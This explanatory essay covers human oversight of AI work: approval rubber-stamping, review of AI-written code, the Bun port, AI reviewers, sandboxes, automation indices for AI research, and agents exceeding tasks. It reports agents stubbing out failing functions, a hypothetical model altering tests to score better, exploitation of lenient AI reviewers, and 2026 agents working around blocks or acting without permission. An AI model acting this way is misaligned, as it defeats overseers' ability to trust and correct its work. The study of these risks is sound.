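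More signatures wouldn't have helped if none of the approvers saw the connection. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out that further review can make up for a reviewer's slips, but not if reviewers don't understand enough to recognize a failure. They also warn that a person who merely approves what a system has already decided provides "a veneer of human oversight".

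Employees said they had asked an AI system for suggestions, but it is unclear whether they used them. They also said they had never thought of the anniversary, but three of the five team members declined to hand over their phones, so the investigators couldn't rule out that someone had planned the offense. The case is therefore much better evidence about approvals than about AI. If an AI system had written the campaign, the same seven people would have had formal authority over it, but in practice the system would have made the decision.

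### Making sure the decider understands

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a short talk from December 2023, John Schulman proposed requiring people to understand a consequential action, such as a large payment or a firing, before they approve it. This would raise E directly. The AI system might have to teach the person the background first, then quiz them on it. Schulman called the idea a leash, though the AI system itself would enforce it.

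The time spent on lessons and quizzes depends almost entirely on which decisions count as consequential. Suppose the booking company's AI system asks for 200 approvals a day and each lesson and quiz takes 15 minutes. That is 50 hours of work a day, or more than six full-time employees in a company of forty. If only five of the 200 requests are consequential, the total is an hour and a quarter. Schulman expected strong pressure to drop the requirement because it slows work down. He thought it was an even more serious flaw that regulators might extend the requirement to jobs AI should be free to do, and compared this to the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

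Schulman described the idea as preliminary and reported no test of it. Research on similar measures gives it partial support. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less blindly on AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. Explanations can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, which is seldom true of strategy. The same review cites work in which people who had fluent help from a language model felt they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. This is a good reason to quiz people rather than ask them whether they understand.

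But a quiz shows only that the person has absorbed the AI system's account. If the account is wrong or leaves out the best alternative, a perfect score means the person now believes it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was linked just as closely to false claims as to true ones. In Aghion and Tirole's model, E is the chance that the decider finds out *independently* what each project would bring, and a lesson from the adviser isn't independent. Someone other than the AI system would have to write at least some of the questions. A colleague at the booking company might ask the manager what would have to be true for the hospital plan to fail, and have the manager answer before reading the AI system's memo.

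Leaving enforcement to the AI system is also a problem, because the system would then decide which of its actions are consequential. Under a strict task restriction, people would have to make that meta-level decision. A separate program with a fixed list could flag payments and dismissals, but it couldn't recognize a case like the phone-number fix, where a routine change determines what the company can do years later.

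### When a score counts as the decision

Legislators and judges have had to decide when a person's involvement in a decision is more than a formality. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company could try to avoid the rule by having software produce a score and an employee make the decision.

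The Court of Justice of the European Union limited that escape route in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

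The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender didn't know how the score worked. SCHUFA knew but wouldn't have had to explain it. The Court therefore looked past formal authority to something close to real authority. The ruling doesn't specify how often a lender must depart from the scores before it no longer draws strongly on them. It also protects individuals from decisions about them, so it doesn't cover a company that lets AI set its strategy.

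California's Senate Bill 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. An employer that relied *primarily* on such a system would have needed a human reviewer to gather and consider other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation. A 2026 California law now addresses firing by AI alone.

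The effect of any rule of this kind depends heavily on the word "alone". Suppose an AI system at a large employer sends a manager a list of forty people to dismiss, and the manager approves it in two minutes. Formally, a person has made the decision. A ban on dismissal by AI alone will change little here unless, like the vetoed bill, it also requires the reviewer to look at evidence the system didn't supply. That requirement raises E, which a signature alone doesn't change.

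*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two conditions for meaningful human control. The system's behavior must respond to the person's reasons, and it must be traceable to someone who understood the system and could influence it. The case of the manager with the list of forty meets neither condition, regardless of whose signature is in the personnel file.

Aghion and Tirole suggest finding out who has real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but they warn that subordinates may not propose what they expect to be rejected. A low count may therefore mean that the advice is good, that nobody reads it, or that the adviser has learned what will be approved. A company could separate these explanations by occasionally submitting a recommendation it knows is flawed and recording whether the reviewer stops it. At Starbucks Korea, a blank design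 file would have identified the approvers who never opened it.

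## Keeping people in charge of code approval

A company makes few strategic decisions in a year but may accept hundreds of code changes in a week. Each acceptance is a meta-level decision, which a task restriction reserves for people. Code approval therefore takes up most of the time people spend on these decisions, and AI systems now write code much faster than people can read it.

### How a change reaches the product

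Software teams keep their code in a shared repository and build the product from its main version. A change usually gets there in six steps:

1. The author, who may be a person or an AI agent, edits a copy of the main version.
2. The author opens a *pull request*, which shows the lines added and removed and explains what they are for.
3. Automated tests run on the edited copy.
4. One or more reviewers read the change and approve it, reject it or ask for corrections.
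5. A person or a program *merges* the change, making it part of the main version.
6. The company releases the new version, often to a small share of users first.

A team can undo a bad merge because the repository keeps every earlier version, but reverting the code doesn't reverse what it did while it was running.

An agent working on a copy may have no access to customers' records, but once someone merges its code, the code may run on servers that have it. A merged change can also widen the agent's permissions, stop a log from recording certain commands or delete a test that would have exposed a fault. Any of these could be a few lines in a pull request that also fixes a real bug.

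Merged code can become part of the software an AI system runs on. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on Bun, a program that executes JavaScript. Claude models rewrote Bun in Rust in May 2026. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Claude Code has used the new version since a release on June 17. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) checked the released program in July and found the names of 563 source files from the rewrite. Neither reports harm from the change.

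Under a rule that only people approve code, the repository would have to block merges that no person had approved and prevent AI systems from changing that setting. The reviewer would also have to understand the change well enough to object to it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calls approval without comprehension "meaningless". The company would need enough such reviewers to keep up with its AI systems.

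### What happened when output tripled

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because it can't trace every line Claude wrote and other programs generated some of the remaining lines. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates the productivity gain, but a reviewer has to read unproductive lines too. If a colleague still read everything each engineer merged, everyone would have eight times as much to read. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck but doesn't give the share of changes that a person still reads.

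*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records supplied by a mid-sized software company to track 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers compared each person's monthly output before and after starting. To account for company-wide trends, they also looked at colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their main analysis, the researchers estimate that AI caused a 1.46-fold increase, but the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use the tools.

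Review changed much more than the company's productivity target would suggest.

| Measure | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 1 (baseline) | 3.1 times as many |
| Number of people reviewing | 1 (baseline) | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
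| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. For every 100 pull requests before the goal, there were 310 by April 2026. The number that got no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99, while the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. People were reviewing more code than before, but the amount of unreviewed code grew much faster.

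The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. They may have read those carefully, so this isn't proof of carelessness. When people did review code labeled as AI-written, they were no more lenient with it. They wrote about 9% more comments on it than on other changes of similar size by the same developer, and took about 20% longer to merge it.

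The company kept up by letting some code changes bypass its human reviewers. Late in the period, it began using AI review with automatic approval, which shortened the average wait. Changes that still got written human comments did not move faster. The slowest tenth of them took more than about 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge.

The share of merged changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues interpret as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is much weaker evidence about safety, because developers reverse a change when they notice a problem, and they are unlikely to notice a change that quietly stops a log from recording something. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories, so other firms may see smaller increases in output.

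In open-source projects, too, people seem to give AI-written code at least as much attention as other code when they review it, but much of it gets no explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review when the code was AI-generated. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for code written by people alone.

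### A million lines in eleven days

The Bun port shows how far the amount of AI-written code can exceed what people can read. Sumner, who joined Anthropic when it bought Bun in December 2025, wanted to move the program from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of a Claude model worked on the port at once, and after 11 days Sumner merged the change, which added 1,009,272 lines.

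To read just the original code in that time, one person working eight hours a day would have had to read about 6,085 lines an hour, or 100 a minute. The table shows how long a full reading would take at three assumed speeds.

| Assumed speed | Time to read the 535,496 old lines | Time to read the 1,009,272 new lines | Reviewers needed to read the new lines in 11 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lines an hour | 335 working days | 631 working days | 58 |
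| 500 lines an hour | 134 working days | 252 working days | 23 |
| 1,000 lines an hour | 67 working days | 126 working days | 12 |

Sumner estimates that porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, or roughly 700 working days in total. Reading all the new code at 500 lines an hour would take about a third as many days. With a full human review, the company would still have saved a great deal of labor, but it would have lost most of the speed unless it could find 23 people who knew the code well enough to judge it.

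Sumner reviewed the process instead. One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for faults in it. These reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner checked that they were catching real discrepancies and read "a lot of the code" himself, comparing it with the original.

When he found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions rather than correcting the code by hand. He once asked the agents to get the compiler to accept every part, and they began replacing the failing functions with empty stand-ins. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running and all passed.

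A person approved the port, but he couldn't have judged every line. He had authority over the method and relied on tests and AI reviewers to check most of the code. The port is known to have broken 19 things that worked before, and the team has fixed them all. The first Rust version also fixes 128 bugs found in the last Zig version.

Two of the regressions suggest that human review would have helped only sometimes. In one, a line looked almost the same in both languages, but Rust omits that kind of line from release builds, so a necessary step stopped running. An experienced reviewer could easily have missed that. In the other, an agent had set a limit to 64 instead of the original 2,048, and large projects hit it. A reviewer would probably have questioned the number, because a comment beside it marked it as a placeholder.

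Reviewing the process suited this project unusually well because the old program gave an exact standard for the new one, the tests already existed, and engineers who understood the Zig code could recognize its structure in Rust. But when an AI system writes a new feature, there is no earlier version to compare it with, and the same system may also write the tests.

### AI systems as reviewers

Many companies now use AI to review code before or instead of people. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI reviewers catch bugs that people had found and confirmed. They traced each bug back to the pull request that introduced it, then asked AI agents to review that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. An agent succeeded if one of its five most serious comments identified the bug. Their benchmark has 1,000 tasks from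 98 open-source repositories and 800 from private code at one large company.

On the open-source tasks, the best agent caught 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for the best result from a model released five months earlier. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. The second figure is encouraging because those bugs had already got past whatever review the projects used. Performance on the private code was up to 25.5% worse, partly because more of the bugs there depended on knowledge of the wider project.

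Anthropic found a lower rate for past incidents on its claude.ai service, where automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Bugs that cause incidents may be harder to catch than typical ones, since they have already passed the company's other checks.

These results don't show how well AI reviewers would catch deliberate sabotage. The benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, and they were presumably accidental. Yang and colleagues also found that agents sometimes accepted a misleading pull request description or code comment as true. An AI author that benefited from approval could exploit this. Sumner's practice of withholding the author's reasoning gives some protection, but the reviewer still sees code comments because they are part of the change.

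Models from the same family may also be lenient toward each other's work. To guard against this, Yang and colleagues scored the reviews by majority vote among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three judges' agreement was 0.95 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Family bias therefore probably had little effect on the scores, but the judges only had to decide whether a comment described a known bug. Their agreement doesn't measure how lenient a model would be when deciding whether unfamiliar code from its own family is safe.

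Shared blind spots weaken review even without favoritism. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 9% of faults get past both, but if they miss the same faults, 30% do. Giving two copies of Claude separate instructions makes them less likely to repeat one another's reasoning, but they still have the same training, so using a model from another company is a better precaution.

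Adding AI review to human review doesn't always help. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The developers found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

### Restricted access instead of step-by-step approval

Coding agents also pause mid-task for approval before running commands that might do harm. The journalist Timothy Lee describes using Claude Code this way in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*. He often didn't understand what the agent was trying to do or why, soon tired of the requests, and gave it blanket permission for many common commands. Automation bias makes such requests a weak safeguard even for people who keep answering them.

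Lee thinks companies can avoid most of these requests by limiting what an agent can reach. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege, which means giving each worker or program only the access its task requires. The principle is hard to apply strictly to employees, who switch between tasks all week. It is easier to apply to AI, because a company can run a separate copy of the agent for each task in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment containing only the files it needs. If the result is bad, someone deletes the copy and starts again. People review the finished work before release.

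Lee's proposal is a better use of human attention than approving individual commands. But a sandbox limits only what the agent does while writing the code. Once someone merges the code, it runs outside the sandbox with whatever access the product has. The proposal therefore still depends on the review before release, which the volume of code has strained.

Lee expected programmers to spend more time on code review as AI took over routine coding, and he thought it implausible that competition would make organizations abandon human review altogether. The company that He and colleagues studied only partly fits this, because people reviewed more code in total but the share of code they reviewed fell by 21 percentage points. Lee's prediction is more likely to hold for the banks, hospitals and manufacturers he emphasizes, where mistakes are serious and approval is already slow. Lee points out that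 a month spent reviewing a factory's design matters little if construction takes years. Software has no such delay, so human review is often the longest wait left.

A reader replied to Lee that a sandbox works only if the AI system can't break out of it, and that approval works only if the system can't talk people into agreeing. Lee doesn't expect superintelligence, so his argument is mainly about systems that ordinary security can contain. The reader's objection becomes more serious as systems get better at hacking and persuasion.

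### Tests, proofs and selective reading

Automated tests can check far more behavior than any reviewer can. Bun's tests made more than a million checks on each of three kinds of computer, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests to get the port through. The tests still missed the 19 regressions, because a test covers only what its author thought to check. Tests also can't safeguard approval if the AI system can change them in the same pull request as the code. A repository could prevent this by requiring a person to approve any change to a test.

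*Formal verification*, the kind of proof Aguirre hopes for, goes further by showing mathematically that a program meets a written specification, but so far it is feasible only for short programs. The Rust compiler gives a limited guarantee of this kind by ruling out certain memory errors, except in sections of code that developers mark "unsafe". About 4% of Bun's Rust code was in such sections when Sumner wrote. The compiler accepted all 19 regressions because none broke the rules it enforces. Even with a complete proof, people must still decide whether the specification describes what they want. A program could meet its specification and still carry out an unwise change to an agent's permissions.

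A company can also have people read only the most sensitive changes. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review and monitoring which code people no longer read. Suppose the booking company gets 300 pull requests a week, of which 15 affect permissions, logs, tests, training scores or the merge rules. At 15 minutes each, reading all 300 would take 75 hours, while reading the 15 would take less than four.

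Those 15 are hard to find. A program can flag changes to the file that sets permissions, but that file may rely on a general function for comparing user names. A fault in that function could let the wrong person in without any change to the permissions file. The phone-number fix would also go unflagged, because it affects nothing on the list. For a project like the Bun port, the list would save reviewers little work, because the whole program is part of an AI system's surroundings and every line would count as sensitive.

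Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would check whether people understand a sample of the work they are responsible for. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. Independent auditors would pick a completed piece of work, however many pull requests it contained, and question the people responsible without letting them use AI. Together, those people would have to explain its design, how the code behaves and how they produced it. If they couldn't, they would have to stop developing it and hold back any release that depended on it until they could. Repeated failures would suspend the whole team's right to release.

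Random audits should work better against widespread neglect than against a single bad change. If nobody understands 5% of a company's projects, an audit of 30 chosen at random has a 79% chance of including at least one of those projects. If one project in 1,000 contains sabotage, the same audit has only a 3% chance of selecting it, and the people questioned might understand everything about that project except the sabotaged lines. The proposal is untested, but the prospect of an audit could make people read code more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more often.

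## Keeping people in charge of how AI systems are built

Besides decisions about code, a task restriction reserves for people the other meta-level decisions in developing a model, such as what it learns from and when to release it. But AI systems now carry out much of the research in which these decisions arise, and many of the decisions look like routine steps in an experiment.

### Decisions that shape a model

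| Decision | What someone has to settle | How it can change the model |
|---|---|---|
| Research priorities | Which problems to work on, and how much computing power each gets | Work on longer tasks produces models that can act alone for longer |
| Objectives and rewards | Which behavior training strengthens | A reward for passing tests can teach a model to tamper with them |
| Training data | Which texts and practice tasks the model learns from | A model that never practices asking questions will seldom ask any |
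| Evaluations | Which tests the model must pass, and what counts as passing | A fault that nobody tests for can carry over into the next model |
| Permissions | Which data, tools and computers an AI system may use during the work | Wider access lets a faulty system do more damage |
| Release | Whether to train a larger version, pause or put the model into use | A released model can affect people outside the company |

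A company can decide on its research priorities and releases at a few meetings a year, but choices about data, rewards and evaluations come up in almost every experiment.

In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research organization Epoch AI tries to list all the work involved in AI research, dividing it into more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The "decide" phase covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources, but assembling datasets comes under "build". A company could therefore reserve the "decide" phase for people and still let an AI system choose its successor's training data. Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt and warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research.

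### Proposals to reserve them

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, name three groups of decisions that should require human oversight:

- The system's core mission, which means setting or changing its objectives or reward functions.
- Key milestones, including upgrades, debugging, maintenance and deployment.
- Access to key infrastructure, such as confidential information, powerful outside tools and energy supplies. This group also includes authorizing an emergency shutdown.

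The aim is to keep AI systems from gradually extending their own autonomy. Wang and colleagues say the list is incomplete, and it doesn't mention research priorities, training data or evaluations. Leaving out training data is a serious gap, because a system that can't change its reward function could achieve a similar effect by choosing different practice tasks. The list does include debugging, which is too broad because it could send hundreds of ordinary repairs to people every week. It also includes emergency shutdown, but requiring a person's approval for every shutdown would disable automatic circuit breakers like those Manheim describes.

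An older essay, *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, proposes a broader restriction based on control theory. An open-loop system carries out its plan without responding to the results, like a heater on a timer. A closed-loop system measures the results and adjusts, like a heater with a thermostat. The essay recommends restricting AI that can change its own behavior without a training process that includes a person. The restriction would most likely be a moratorium, especially on AI systems that improve themselves or train other AI systems. If a system can't improve without a person, someone has a chance to object to each improvement. The essay's guess, given without a calculation, is that such a moratorium might make people 20% safer.

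It also concedes five problems:

1. No real system is completely open-loop.
2. Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop when someone connects them.
3. A language model whose training has ended may still adapt through its memory or the text in front of it.
4. A closed-loop system could pass for an open-loop one until it was too late to control it.
5. People will keep improving open-loop systems, which can become dangerous that way too.

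One reader objected that the proposal gains safety only by severely limiting what AI can do, and was told that this was the intention. Another pointed out that factories have used closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s. Engineers keep these safe by limiting how far and how fast the controller may change a setting. Such limits are a more practical model for regulation than a ban on feedback, and they resemble the cumulative limits that would have made Intel's leaders stop and look.

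The proposal also depends on how much a person must do to count as part of the process. Suppose an AI system designs twenty experiments, runs them and picks the best one, and a researcher approves the result in five minutes. A person took part in the training, so the rule permits it, but the AI system made nearly all the choices.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say people still decide

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

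OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. That statement covers the first and last rows of the table above, but not rewards, training data or evaluations.

OpenAI supports its account by classifying the text its coding agents produce. Agents did more of every kind of research work between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of their output. This measure could easily miss a transfer of authority to agents, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. People also have less time to follow each agent's work. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organization were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked, up from less than one before June.

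Anthropic has published a more direct measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale. Anthropic calls the steps automation levels (AL).

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All the work |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally with lookups, ideas or wording | Work as they did before |
| AL2, "assists" | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Direct most of the work and review everything |
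| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts under close direction | Make the choices and put the parts together |
| AL4, "leads" | Does most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the results |
| AL5, "autonomous" | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL5, a system would find a problem, work out what to do, test a solution and put it into use without human involvement.

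For a task restriction, the step from AL3 to AL4 matters more than the step from AL4 to AL5. At AL3, a person makes the choices as they arise, but at AL4 the person mainly judges what the AI returns. If the index is right, about a quarter of Anthropic's research work moved beyond AL3 in six months.

One problem with the index is that Claude rates its own contribution. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July records, including messages on Slack, its internal chat system, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Both would probably miss the same things, such as a decision two researchers made over lunch and never wrote down, which would make Claude's share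 look too large. People outside the company could rate a random sample of the same tasks to measure the error.

Even an accurate rating wouldn't show how closely people supervise. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A later check flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those go to a person. Researchers also supervise their own agents, so people see more than those 50 cases. But Anthropic counted more than a billion agent decisions that month. If only one in 100,000 affected a future model's character or abilities, people would have had more than 300 to consider every day.

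### An outside look at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent study of Anthropic's research, based on 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. Its main finding was that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, The Indian Express). People remained in control and mostly used AI as a research assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

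These figures measure the speed of progress, not who made which decision, but they do show how unreliable impressions from inside a company can be. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while its models were improving about twice as fast. The two figures measure different things, since faster work at one step can be held up by a slower one, but the gap is still very large. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey as poor evidence about the risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

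Outsiders can't fully check the November study either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but said the redacted details could show other developers how to speed up. He also wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

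People at Anthropic also decide whether a model has crossed the company's own warning thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. People did make this reserved decision, but independent reviewers with access to much of the same data doubted their conclusion. Reserving a decision for people doesn't settle which people should make it, and a company has a commercial interest in finding that its models are still below the threshold.

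### From a priority to a trained model

Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that people made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the execution decisions. This division seems less reassuring in AI research, where execution includes many choices that shape the next model.

In an invented example, the research director of an AI company decides that the next model should fix more bugs in large programs. A researcher passes this on to an AI agent working at AL4, and the agent makes the following choices.

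| The agent's choice | Why it looks routine | Effect on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on 30,000 of 50,000 old bug reports, leaving out those that no automatic test can score | Training needs a score for every attempt | It gets little practice at asking what a customer wants, because most such cases were among those left out |
| Measure success by the share of bugs for which all tests pass | Many projects use this metric | It learns to do whatever makes tests pass |
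| Allow 300 actions per bug and give the reward at the end | The score goes up | It learns to act for the sake of distant results |
| Spread the work over 64 machines | The work finishes sooner | Almost none |
| Try 20 training recipes and keep the one that scores best | Researchers do this all the time | It inherits the winner's side effects |
| Stop training after 4,000 steps, when the score levels off | More training would waste computing power | It keeps any bad habits it picked up late in training |
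| Send the researcher a one-page summary with the final score | The researcher is busy | The researcher approves it without knowing about the other choices |

After reading that the model now fixes 72% of bugs, the researcher approves the recipe for the company's main training run. The director set the priority and the researcher gave the final approval, so the company could truthfully say that people decide what to work on and which results to pursue. Nobody would call any of the agent's seven choices strategic, but six of them affect the successor.

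A lot can depend on one of these choices, such as the stopping point. Suppose the model sometimes alters the tests so that a bug counts as fixed.

| Training steps | Bugs that count as fixed | Bugs where the model altered the tests | Bugs really fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% | 1% | 60% |
| 2,000 | 68% | 2% | 66% |
| 3,000 | 71% | 6% | 65% |
| 4,000 | 72% | 15% | 57% |

After 4,000 steps, the model fixes fewer bugs than it did after 1,000 and tampers with tests 15 times as often, yet 4,000 steps is the best place to stop by the agent's metric. The agent can make this mistake without a hidden aim, just by using the metric it chose at the start.

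Picking the best of 20 recipes can also mislead the researcher. If all 20 are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner's score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. Testing the winner again on new bugs would remove this bias, but someone has to know that 19 other recipes were tried to see why the retest is needed.

These effects can compound, because the company will probably use the new model for its next round of research. A model that seldom asks questions and sometimes alters tests would then be choosing data and metrics for its successor.

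Under the authorization list from Wang and colleagues, a person would have to approve the reward in the example and the deployment of the finished model. The list wouldn't cover the choice of bug reports, and it probably wouldn't cover the stopping point either.

A company could do better by having a person set a few rules before the agent starts. These would specify the metric, the acceptable reasons for leaving out data, the maximum number of actions per task and when to stop. The agent would also have to report what it left out and how many recipes it tried. Setting the rules takes perhaps an hour, far less than supervising every step. But like the tests for the Bun port, the rules would miss any problem nobody had foreseen.

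### How well AI systems judge research

How much of AI development people should keep for themselves depends partly on whether they do it better than AI systems. AI systems have improved quickly at research with a known answer. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic reports that AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing a result takes skill, but the original researchers have already chosen the question, the data and the metric.

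An experiment at Anthropic gave AI systems more freedom. Nine copies of Claude Opus looked for better ways to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. Researchers score such methods by the performance gap recovered:

(trained model's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60 and the strong one could reach 80, a method that gets the strong model to 70 has recovered half the gap. The agents recovered 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. They did this on small models from the Qwen family. When Anthropic applied the winning method to a Claude Sonnet model of the kind it sells, the improvement was not statistically significant, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's Claude AARs Hit 0.97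 PGR in Lab, Fail on Production Models* (2026), which draws on an article in The Decoder.

The agents were therefore far better than people at searching for a method once they had a score to aim for, but their success on that score was weak evidence that the method would work where the company needed it. The failed transfer shows the value of testing a result outside the setting that produced it. A person can insist on such a test without understanding how the method works. The failure doesn't show that people would have chosen a better method, and the method might still have a small benefit that the trial could not detect.

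OpenAI's data on ordinary research work suggest that people also still contribute during a task. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An automatic classifier produced this figure and counted only tasks with a clear outcome, which leaves out much of the work that depends on judgment.

The figures also don't show why people intervened. If they were correcting mistakes, they will have less to do as agents improve, and reserving those choices for people will eventually slow the work without making it better. If they were telling the agent what they wanted, a more capable agent will still need those instructions. The same distinction applies to the decisions in the table at the start. People may soon have little to add to the choice of the next experiment, but they can still usefully decide what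 a model is for, what behavior would make it unacceptable, what it may access and whether to release it despite the remaining risk, because these decisions depend on what people value and how much risk they will accept.

Pausing a model is another decision people can make without matching an AI system's research skill, but its effect may be narrower than they expect. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power devoted to Astra fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analyzed. Computing power for other models grew by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. To slow the research as a whole, people would also have had to decide what to do with the freed computing power.

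## What AI agents have done beyond their assigned tasks

Reserving decisions for people does little good if an AI agent with a small, well-defined job doesn't keep to it. In 2026, AI companies and government testers reported a series of cases in which agents with such jobs attacked systems outside their assignment, worked around a block, or carried on without permission. Most of these agents appear to have been trying to finish the task or get credit for it. There is much less evidence that they were trying to protect themselves, the motive that narrow tasks are supposed to remove.

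### Overreach, misreading and self-interest

Suppose the booking company asks its AI agent to repair a slow report, and the agent uses an administrator's account that nobody assigned to it. There are three possible explanations:

- *Overreach*: the agent recognized that the account was off limits but used it anyway, because it could not repair the report otherwise. It pursued the task, or the score that stands for the task, too far.
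- *Misreading*: the agent got the limit wrong. Nobody had mentioned the account, and it treated silence as permission.
- *Self-interest*: the agent used the account to stop the company from replacing it, or to serve some other aim that nobody had given it.

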